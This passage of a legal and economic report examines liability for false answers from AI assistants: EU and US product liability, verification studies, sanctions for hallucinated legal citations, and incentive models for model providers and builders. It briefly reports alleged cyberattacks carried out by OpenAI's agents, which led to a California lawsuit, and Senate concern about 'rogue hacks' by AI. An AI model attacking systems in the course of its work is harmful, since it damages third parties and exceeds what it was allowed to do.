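A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The institute stresses that the test concerns safety, not usefulness, and that some errors in software are unavoidable. The injured customer therefore can't win just by showing that the answer was wrong. The companies could argue that an error about coverage makes the assistant unreliable but not unsafe. The customer's best reply is that people foreseeably skip treatment when they read on their insurer's website that they would have to pay for it. A warning that AI makes mistakes would not make an otherwise defective product safe.

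The customer normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

1. If the customer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a screenshot and a medical report, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This could include logs and test results, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
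3. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the customer only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can then try to disprove it.

The directive does not harmonize the rules on evidence held by third parties. A customer who sues only the insurer may therefore not be able to get the model provider's records, which is a reason to sue all three companies. Christiane Wendehorst, one of the institute's main authors, told Bertuzzi that the third rule was a "loose cannon" because nobody could predict how national courts would use it.

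Causation may be the hardest part, because the customer made a decision between reading the answer and suffering the injury. Under the directive, national law determines whether that decision breaks the causal link. A court can also reduce the compensation if the customer was careless, for example by ignoring a letter from the insurer that confirmed the coverage.

### Countries that are not ready

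EU countries must write a directive into national law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive where things stand with member state transposition* lists only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as finished, with twelve other countries at the draft stage. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the October press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Austria, where the horseradish case began, the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

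If a country misses the deadline, an injured customer generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts have to interpret national law in line with the directive where possible, but the wording of an old statute may limit how far they can do so.

### The law that might have helped with the €900 bill

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for claimants to obtain evidence and prove their case in ordinary fault-based claims. Those claims can cover purely financial losses where national law allows it, so the directive might have been more useful to the customer with the €900 bill. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

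That customer now has to rely on national law to sue the model provider. German tort law generally doesn't compensate financial harm caused by carelessness when the parties have no contract, while French law has no such general exclusion. In both countries the customer would have to show the provider was at fault, without the help the proposal offered.

Some politicians want to revive the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act doesn't cover the €900 bill, because it gives customers no right to compensation.

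### Component makers in the United States

US product liability law varies by state. The leading statements of that law cover tangible products, but courts no longer rule out treating software as a product, according to the European Law Institute. Many states have a rule for component makers. Under its usual wording, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the final product and the integration made that product defective.

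A company that sells a sound, general-purpose part is therefore not normally responsible for what the buyer makes with it. A model provider could compare its model to such a part, since thousands of builders use it for different purposes. The comparison would be less convincing if the model often left out conditions stated in documents it was given, or if the provider's engineers had helped design the insurer's assistant.

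The best-known attempt to apply this rule to a language model is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. She also sued Google, where the app's founders had developed language models. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including the claim that Google was liable as a component maker.

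The order gives only limited support for suing an ordinary model provider. At that stage Conway had to accept Garcia's allegations as true, including that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. A provider that rents out a model on standard terms is much less involved. The order also concerned harm allegedly caused by emotional dependence and missing safeguards for minors, not by a factual error.

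Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. A model provider could use that distinction to argue that "your policy doesn't cover physiotherapy" is an expression, much as a European provider would use the horseradish ruling. The injured customer would have to point to a design fault, such as the model's tendency to guess when it has no evidence. Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

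The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. The European Law Institute still listed it as pending in June 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Several senators from both parties later called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their main concern was misuse such as cyberattacks, so the proposal may do little for people who receive wrong answers.

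### Recourse between the companies

Under the EU directive, a company that has compensated an injured person can pursue other companies liable for the same damage. National law determines how they share the cost. This right covers the knee injury but not the €900 bill, because no company is liable for that bill under the directive.

The directive also lets anyone who has legally taken over an injured person's claim bring it in that person's place. A health insurer that paid for a customer's second knee operation might take over the customer's claim for those costs and sue the model provider. It would then benefit from the easier rules on proof, even though the directive gives companies no claims of their own. The model provider would presumably reply that the insurer had helped cause the injury by offering the assistant.

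Under the directive, a company that builds a small software maker's product into its own can also agree in the contract not to claim the money back from that maker if the software is defective. The maker must have fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, counting linked companies. The software firm could seek such an agreement from an insurer that offers the assistant under its own brand.

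Large AI companies don't qualify for this rule, but Bertuzzi warned that they might ask builders for similar waivers anyway. The directive prohibits contractual limits on liability only toward the injured person, so national law decides whether a model provider's liability cap is enforceable against the software firm. Germany, for example, lets courts strike down unfair standard terms between businesses.

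To recover the €900 bill, the insurer depends on its contract with the software firm. Bauer (2026) likewise notes in *The Institutional Window* that business-to-business relationships in expert services remain subject to national contract and tort law. A promise that "the assistant will work properly" would leave much open to dispute. The insurer could more easily enforce a promise that every coverage answer will include any referral requirement, provided that it sent the current terms and the logs show that the search found them.

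### When a supplier advertises its accuracy

A supplier that makes no promise about accuracy in its contract may still make claims about accuracy in its advertising. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarized patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have deceived the hospitals.

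The company denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. The settlement requires it to explain what such figures mean and how it calculated them if it advertises them, and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. No court ruled on the claim, so the settlement is not a precedent. But the case shows that a public authority can act over accuracy figures aimed at business customers even if no patient has been hurt.

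Such a figure is very hard to verify, and few hospitals could do it before signing a contract. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging among other things that the company had misled the public about the safety of its AI. The suit followed alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents and does not concern false answers, but it could show how closely courts will examine what a provider says about its models.

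If the software firm sued its provider over an advertised hallucination rate, it would normally have to show that the figure was false, that it relied on the figure, and that this caused its loss. The provider could reply that the rate was correct for its own test questions, which probably included nothing about German or French health policies. A vague slogan such as "our most reliable model yet" would be an even weaker basis for a claim.

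### The two losses compared

| Route | €900 bill | Knee injury |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sues the insurer | Usually the best route, based on the policy contract or a misleading statement | Possible, if the wrong answer caused the injury |
| Customer sues the model provider under the EU directive | No, because it is pure economic loss | Possible, if courts accept that the answer resulted from a defect in the model |
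| Customer sues the model provider for carelessness | Difficult, and often impossible in Germany | Possible, but the customer has to prove fault |
| Customer sues the model provider as a component maker in the US | Generally no, because product liability excludes purely financial loss | Possible, if the model was defective or the provider helped integrate it |
| Insurer seeks recourse from the software firm | Depends on their contract | Contract, or recourse under national law if both are liable |
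| Software firm seeks recourse from the model provider | Little chance under typical terms | Possible, but a cap may limit the amount |
| Software firm sues over the provider's advertised accuracy | Only with a specific false claim that the firm relied on | Same |

Even a successful claim against the model provider may leave the software firm with most of the cost. Suppose a court awards the injured customer €60,000, and the software firm pays all of it. If the court finds the model provider a third responsible, the firm can claim back €20,000 from the provider. But if a cap like OpenAI's is enforceable, the firm recovers only what it paid for the model in the previous year, which was $300 in the earlier example.

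The customer could instead collect the €60,000 from the model provider, which could then demand the money from the software firm under the firm's indemnity. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter told Bertuzzi that developers should negotiate their own indemnities where they can and consider insuring the remaining risk.

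## Can both companies leave the checking to the user?

Whoever pays for a false answer, both companies would prefer that the user catch it first. The insurer's website might therefore show a warning under the chat box: "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information." The courts in Hamm and Munich gave little weight to the argument that users already know AI can make mistakes, but the warning would still be useful if it made people check.

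To avoid the €900 bill, the customer would have to doubt the reply, look for the rule, find the current version and then act on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people treat false answers and distinguishes between skepticism, verification and reliance. Nearly all the studies it found measured reliance, but few measured skepticism or verification directly. There are also few studies of chatbots that real organizations offer their customers, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with general chatbots or simulated advice.

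### How often people open a source

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 303 people in March 2024. Participants asked their own questions and rated how much they trusted ChatGPT's answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links that the researchers had picked at random from other people's questions.

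Participants checked the citations for only 193 (9.8 percent) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Citations made people trust an answer more, even when the links were random, although relevant links increased trust further. A link can therefore reassure people who never open it. However, the participants had little reason to check, because nothing depended on the answers.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with that instruction, the students clicked on or hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references on every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, but the low rates are consistent with the larger trial.

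People describe themselves as more careful than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI, and most said they verified answers at least some of the time. That may well be true, since 42 percent of the people who saw citations in the 2024 trial checked at least one, even though they left nine answers in ten unchecked. Survey respondents were also more skeptical of medical answers, so an insurance customer might check more often than someone asking out of curiosity.

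If the insurer's customers checked one answer in ten and never missed an error, they would catch about 42 of the 424 wrong answers in the earlier example. The automatic check in that example caught 297. To match it, customers would have to check 70 percent of their answers and still never miss an error.

Checking can also fail, because the link under the reply may open last year's policy.

### What a warning changes

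According to Blanchard and colleagues, general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organization to adopt, but they have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial they describe, Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students help from ChatGPT with diagnoses. Only some students saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the warning did not significantly change how far they followed ChatGPT's advice.

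Bo and colleagues tested a permanent disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people who were solving logic problems and estimating numbers. Each measure reduced excessive reliance on the advice in at least some versions of the experiment, but people generally got no better at telling whether it was good. If a warning had this effect on the insurer's customers, more of them would phone to confirm correct answers, and others would still believe false ones.

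Showing users how confident the model is does not help much either. Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 people, some of whom saw confidence labels, percentages or information about sources. These slightly changed how people viewed an answer, but the effect vanished once they learned whether the answer was correct. In separate interviews, eight users disagreed about what "confidence" meant. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so the user didn't need to.

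More specific help seems to work better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of explanations and sources separately. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or noticed inconsistencies, but explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. In another study in the review, people caught more errors after reading a description of where the system tended to fail.

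The insurer could therefore replace its general warning with "Check whether your plan requires a doctor's referral." That would probably help the physiotherapy customer, but the insurer can write this warning only if it knows the assistant tends to omit referrals. In that case, the software firm can add the referral rule to the reply itself.

People using a model can also do worse than the model does when tested alone. Bean and colleagues, whose trial the review summarizes, gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people using their usual resources. The models are now old, but the gap is a reason for the insurer to test its assistant with real customers.

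### Lawyers, who have to check

Lawyers should be much better at this. They know how to look up a case, usually have a database to search, and are responsible for what they file. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited."

Many lawyers still file invented citations. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few cases in which AI use was only alleged (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. About six weeks earlier it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to the legal software company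 Vaquill (2026).

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. These figures will probably rise as earlier cases are added. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the fourth quarter's total, so some of those cases must belong to earlier quarters.

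Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks there are relatively few cases. If he is right about the cause, providers and builders have done more to reduce invented citations than several years of warnings and fines. But fear of sanctions may also have made lawyers more careful, and the database can't separate the two effects. It also can't show what share of lawyers check their citations, because it leaves out filings that lawyers corrected in time and errors that nobody noticed.

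Penalties vary widely:

- A judge fined one lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).
- A federal judge barred a lawyer from an insurance coverage case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, as reported in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.
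- A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar over filings with at least 46 hallucinations, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.
- A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

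Training users does not always lead them to check AI output. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit in which the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, admitted that he had revised the brief with AI and had not verified its citations. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

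The cases in that brief were real, so a quick search for their names would have found nothing wrong, and somebody had to read them to find the problem. Likewise, if a reply cites the insurer's current policy but omits the referral rule, the user has to read the policy to notice the omission.

Researchers also know how to check citations, but courts rarely penalize them for failing to do so. In a small survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 77 percent of 30 peer reviewers did not check references thoroughly. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented citations and finds that preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction of such errors.

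### When the tool is built for lawyers

Many of these lawyers used general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony. A lawyer who pays for a specialized research tool has more reason to expect accurate answers, since such tools retrieve real cases from a legal database.

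AI legal research tools still make mistakes. A Stanford study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, first released in 2024, found that leading tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. UNC Law Library also cites a 2026 federal appeals case, *United States v. Farris*, on this problem. The Stanford figures describe an early generation of tools, so they may not reflect those a law firm would choose from today. But general models still make mistakes even with web search, as GPT-5.2 did on legal questions in the test by Fan and colleagues.

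A lawyer who blames the tool for invented citations is unlikely to avoid a sanction. Blanchard and colleagues observe that courts have treated such citations as a lawyer's professional failure to check, not as excusable tool errors. A lawyer who tried to recover the fine from the toolmaker would face much the same difficulty as the software firm in the insurer's case, and would need to show that the toolmaker had made a contractual promise or a specific false claim about accuracy.

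Regulators can act on such claims without waiting for a lawyer to sue. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalized an order that included a $193,000 penalty against DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. Such marketing also undermines any warning beside the chat box because it encourages users to assume the answers have already been checked.

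### The RISE Act

A bill in the US Senate would write the professional's responsibility into law. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act on 12 June 2025. Under the text in the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), clients could not sue an AI developer over errors its product made while a licensed professional was using it to serve them. To qualify for this immunity, the developer would have to:

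- publish a model card, a document that covers matters such as the training data, performance metrics and limitations
- publish the product's underlying instructions, leaving out only trade secrets unrelated to safety
- tell professionals clearly about known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses
- update the published documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new way in which the product fails

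A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity only if the delay caused the harm. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and clients could still sue for fraud under state law. The bill's definition of "developer" includes companies that sell AI products under their own brand, so both the model provider and the application builder could qualify.

In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office argues that developers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that different rules in each state discourage investment. The RISE Act's disclosure duties are also a benefit. Its model card must include performance metrics, whereas the EU's minimum list for model documentation requires no test results. But a developer only has to be as rigorous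 as its industry peers, so vague figures are enough if every company publishes them.

The main objection is that a professional can't check what the tool leaves out. If a legal tool invents a case, the lawyer can search for it and learn within a minute that it doesn't exist. But if the tool omits the one case that decides the dispute, the lawyer has nothing to look up and would have to repeat the research to find the gap. The bill counts a "material omission" as an error, so the developer could be immune in both situations, though the immunity is much easier to defend when the tool invents a case.

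Supporters can reply that professionals would at least know a tool's weaknesses before choosing it. That would help a law firm avoid a bad product, but it would not help a lawyer identify which answers are incomplete. The bill also requires disclosure only of known limitations. A developer that tests very little will know of few, and its clients would then have to persuade a court that the lack of testing was reckless.

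The bill has made no visible progress. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025*, lists it as in committee, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* shows no co-sponsors. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes. (FastDemocracy's *RISE Act* page, which records a Senate vote on 9 November 2026, is about a different bill.) Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the opposite change. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

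Even if the RISE Act passed, it would not cover the physiotherapy answer, because the customer is not a professional. It would probably not cover most of an insurer's claims staff either. The bill requires a professional to have a license, a duty of care and a client who has engaged them, and a policyholder does not engage the insurer's employees that way.

### The insurer's customer and its claims staff

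Suppose the insurer also gives the assistant to the employees who decide claims. An employee asks whether a policy covers physiotherapy and gets the same false reply as the customer.

| | Customer | Claims employee |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to doubt the reply | Little, since ten sessions without conditions was the rule until January | Should know about the January change |
| Access to the right answer | A policy document, possibly the old one | The current terms in the claims system |
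| Effort of checking | Find and read the policy, or wait on the phone | A minute or two |
| Experience with the assistant | Perhaps one or two questions a year | Daily use, which reveals recurring errors |
| Cost of not checking | A €900 bill | A wrong decision that the insurer may have to correct |

The customer is the least able to check the assistant's reply, despite having the most to lose from an error. The employee can reasonably take responsibility for checking if the insurer supplies the current terms from a source outside the assistant's document collection. Otherwise the employee would compare the reply with the same outdated clause the assistant used.

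The insurer also has to give employees enough time to check. At two minutes each, checking 10,000 replies a year takes about 333 hours, which most insurers can afford. An employee who has to clear 100 replies an hour has 36 seconds for each and will probably approve many unread. The record of lawyers, who have more training and face personal fines, suggests that a rule requiring staff to check would not be enough by itself. The insurer could insert known errors into a sample of replies and measure how many its employees catch.

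Customers can take on a smaller duty. They know whether they have a doctor's referral, and the insurer can fairly expect them to read a condition that the reply states, as the Dutch complaints body expected of the Bunq customer. But the insurer can't realistically expect them to discover a condition that the reply leaves out.

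## Why might either party skip verification?

Customers can't tell when a reply leaves out a condition, so the application builder or the model provider has to catch the omission. The builder could do more by checking finished replies, and the provider could do more by training its model to guess less. Whether they do so depends largely on how much a false answer harms them, which is often much less than it harms the customer.

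### How liability is meant to make companies careful

The standard economic theory of accidents starts with one company that could cause harm and a victim who can't prevent it. The company spends x on care. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and costs the victim h. The best level of care for society minimizes the total cost, x + p(x)h. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that a company under strict liability bears this total itself, so it chooses that level in its own interest. A negligence rule can produce the same result if the court requires that level of care. A company that meets the requirement owes no damages, so it spends that much and no more.

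Both results assume that victims collect what the law owes them. If only a share q of the harm leads to payment, a company under strict liability minimizes x + q × p(x)h, and it spends little on care when q is small. Shavell proposes raising damages to h/q. If one error in 100 led to a paid claim, each customer who was paid would receive 100 times their loss. The Canadian tribunal compensated Moffatt but awarded nothing on behalf of travelers who never complained.

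Small losses rarely reach court. In one of Shavell's examples, a precaution is certain to prevent the harm and costs one hundredth as much, but suing would cost the victim more than the harm did. Nobody sues, so the company has no reason to take the precaution. A customer who loses €200 because of a wrong answer is often in this position, and may not realize the answer was wrong. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* calls a company that nobody takes to court a "disappearing defendant."

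### The insurer's assistant in euros

In the earlier example, the assistant gave 424 wrong answers to 10,000 questions. Suppose each one costs a customer €200 on average, which makes €84,800 of harm. The software firm could add the check that catches 70 percent of errors. The check costs €800 and prevents €59,360 of harm, or about €74 for every euro spent. (All the figures are invented.)

Suppose also that 1 percent of errors lead to a paid claim, and that the firm has agreed to reimburse the insurer for those claims. The firm then expects to pay €848 without the check and €254 with it. The check saves the firm €594, which is less than its price, so a firm that considers only claims skips it.

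If the company that pays the claims would also run the check, checking is worth its cost once more than 1.35 percent of errors lead to a paid claim. But the software firm saves nothing by checking, however many customers claim, if the insurer pays and can't recover the money.

Similarly, a training fix by the model provider that removes 120 of the 424 errors would prevent €24,000 of harm, but if the provider's contracts protect it from claims, the fix saves it nothing in liability at any claim rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) also concludes that, in general, a party with no exposure to a loss invests too little in preventing it.

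### Would it help to split the loss?

An equal split would give the provider some reason to act. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) shows why sharing can still fall short when a team's joint result is visible but its members' individual efforts are not.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the full proof. A member will put in the right amount of effort only if they bear the whole loss that their slacking causes the team. Since nobody can tell who slacked, a rule for sharing losses would have to impose this loss on every member. If an error costs two companies €200 in total, each would have to lose €200, which adds up to €400. Splitting the €200 between them, equally or unequally, therefore can't give both companies a full incentive to take care.

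The problem disappears if the companies' combined losses can exceed the cost of the error. In Border's example, each team member receives a fixed payment if the joint result reaches a target and nothing if it falls short. The unpaid money has to go to someone outside the team, because otherwise the members would share it afterward. A fine paid to a regulator on top of the customer's compensation could have a similar effect.

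To compare the rules for the insurer's assistant, suppose the provider's fix costs €1,000 for this one product and would prevent 120 errors. The firm's check would catch 84 of those, so if the firm is already checking, the fix prevents only 36 more. Preventing those 36 is worth €7,200, more than the fix costs, so the best outcome is for both companies to act. The table shows what each would do if it considered only its own costs.

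| Errors that lead to a paid claim | Software firm pays all claims | Equal split | Negligence rule for each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Neither acts | Neither acts | Neither acts |
| 2% | Firm checks | Neither acts | Firm checks |
| 5% | Firm checks | Firm checks | Firm checks, provider makes the fix |

Customers suffer €84,800 of harm if neither company acts, €25,440 if only the firm does, and €18,240 if both do.

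At a claim rate of 2 percent, splitting the loss between the firm and the provider makes customers worse off. The check saves €1,187 in claims, which is enough for a firm that pays every claim to run it. With an equal split, the firm keeps only €594 of that saving and skips the check. The split gives the provider an incentive of only €240, far too little to justify a €1,000 fix.

The last column assumes that a court regards the check as proper care for the firm and the fix as proper care for the provider. A company that takes its precaution pays nothing. If only one company skips its precaution, it pays all remaining claims, and if both do, they split the claims equally. At a claim rate of 5 percent, the firm checks, so the provider pays €1,272 in claims unless it makes the fix. Under an equal split, the fix would save the provider only €180.

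The negligence rule does better because it uses information about which member failed to do its part, which the team in Holmstrom's model lacks. That information would be hard for a court to get, since it would have to know that a training fix existed, what it cost, and whether the provider had tried it. The court might also make the provider pay only for the 36 errors its fix would have prevented. The provider would then face €360 in claims and would skip the fix after all.

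None of the three rules works at a claim rate of 1 percent, because 99 out of 100 errors still cost the companies nothing.

### Builders that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines people and companies whose assets don't cover the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. Under strict liability, such a party takes too little care, and if its assets are low enough, it takes none. It may also engage in a risky activity too often.

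This matters for a small software firm because one error can affect many customers. If last year's physiotherapy clause misled 2,000 customers and each faced a €900 bill, the total would be €1.8 million. A firm with €50,000 in assets has no more financial reason to prevent that loss than a loss of €50,000.

Shavell finds that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care avoids liability altogether. Under strict liability, proper care only makes liability less likely. A firm with €50,000 might therefore pay €800 for a check that a court would accept as proper care under a negligence rule, even if it could never pay for a large batch of errors.

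A large model provider could afford the damages, but its contracts usually leave the software firm responsible for claims. A standard theorem holds that a regulator can divide penalties among the responsible parties in any way without changing the outcome. Pommey (2026) shows that the theorem fails when the parties may be unable to pay, so in those cases it matters which party the regulator pursues.

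### Quality that the buyer cannot see

Liability would matter less if buyers could tell reliable assistants from unreliable ones. Shavell points out in his survey that customers who knew products' risks perfectly would pay less for risky ones, so makers would have the right incentive to reduce risk even if nobody sued.

The insurer is unlikely to have that knowledge when it chooses a supplier. Suppose one firm sells the assistant with the check, which reduces wrong answers from 4.2 to 1.3 percent, and another sells it without the check for less. The insurer tries each product on 20 typical questions. The unchecked assistant has a 42 percent chance of answering them all correctly, compared with 77 percent for the checked one. The insurer could easily see two perfect demonstrations and buy the cheaper product. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, it would need roughly 470 questions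 for each product and someone who knows all the answers.

The drawbacks of checking are much easier to notice than its benefits. In the earlier example, the check also withheld about 460 good replies. A buyer may count a declined answer as a failure, but will take a fluent false answer for a success unless they already know the rule. Model providers face the same problem when tests give no credit for abstaining.

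After the sale, the insurer's customers are even less able to judge accuracy, and someone wrongly told that a treatment isn't covered may never discover the error.

### How model makers and builders share the work

A builder and a model provider don't have to accept whatever division of effort the law suggests. They can bargain over it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model this as a game between a "generalist" that makes a model and a "specialist" that adapts it:

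1. The two companies agree on how to share the product's revenue. The provider receives a share δ, and the adapter receives the rest.
2. The provider invests in the model's performance.
3. The adapter sees the result and decides how much to add.

The model assumes that both companies know each other's costs and that revenue rises with performance. In the simplest version, revenue equals performance, and each further improvement costs more than the one before. The provider's cost is c<sub>0</sub> times the square of its contribution, and the adapter's is c<sub>1</sub> times the square of its own. Each company then contributes until the next improvement costs more than its share of the extra revenue:

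provider's contribution = δ / 2c<sub>0</sub>

adapter's contribution = (1 − δ) / 2c<sub>1</sub>

A provider with all the bargaining power may still choose to share revenue. Suppose the provider's cost parameter, c<sub>0</sub>, is 1 and the adapter's, c<sub>1</sub>, is 0.5, so the adapter can improve the product at lower cost. If the provider takes all the revenue, the adapter contributes nothing and the provider earns 0.25. If the provider gives the adapter a third of the revenue, the adapter does enough work to raise the provider's profit to 0.33. For the same reason, the provider could gain by paying the adapter to check answers, if checking brought in more revenue.

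When there are many adapters, each falls into one of three groups: contributors improve the AI model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers stay out of the market. An adapter free-rides when the product is already profitable but its share of the revenue from a further improvement wouldn't cover the cost. Thin wrappers are a real-world equivalent. If the insurer can't tell whether the software firm checks replies, checking brings in no revenue, and the economic model predicts that the firm won't do it.

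The 2023 game has no accidents, liability or regulator. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds a minimum safety level that the law can impose on either company, and proves that a weak rule for the adapter alone can make the product less safe. The table shows the paper's simplest case, in which both companies have the same costs and a safer product earns more. The figures follow from the paper's formulas, assuming the companies split revenue equally.

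| Rule | Provider adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5, adapter must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the provider contributes to safety because a safer product earns it more money. Once the law requires the adapter to reach a safety level of 0.49, the provider can stop contributing and leave all the safety work to the adapter. The adapter stays in the market because it still makes a tiny profit, but the product ends up slightly less safe than before.

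Suitable rules for both companies make the product safer and both companies richer. An informal promise wouldn't achieve this, because whichever company moves last would gain by doing less than it agreed to. Laufer and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would gain from cooperating but each does better individually by not cooperating. They suggest this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

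*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a newer model and reaches a different conclusion about the danger of weak rules. It considers one provider that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might misstate cancellation terms. Only the agencies bear the cost of accidents, but the provider still has some reason to make its AI model safer because it can then charge them a higher fee.

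In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for the agencies never reduces what either side invests. Tsoy attributes the difference from an earlier paper's result to that paper's simplified costs and its lack of direct competition and detailed bargaining. Competition among the agencies generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, but it can also reduce those profits so much that total investment falls.

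The provider may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit of a safer model. Its customers, the application builders, would together be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates its fee separately, so the provider never receives that money. On the other hand, one improvement serves every customer, so a provider with enough customers may invest so much that they stop investing in safety themselves.

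Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies, so it isn't clear which model better describes the market for AI assistants. Both models may also overstate the incentive to prevent false answers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, companies earn more from a safer product, and in Tsoy's, agencies lose money when an accident happens. Neither incentive would apply to an answer that wrongly discourages a customer from seeking treatment if nobody traces the harm back to the assistant. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out the direct harm that accidents cause to consumers.

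### What checking costs, and what companies disclose

The price of a check can matter to a builder even when it looks small. The €800 in the example comes to 8 cents a question, well above the roughly 3 cents the firm paid for the model itself in the earlier calculation, and a firm that competes on price would notice the added cost.

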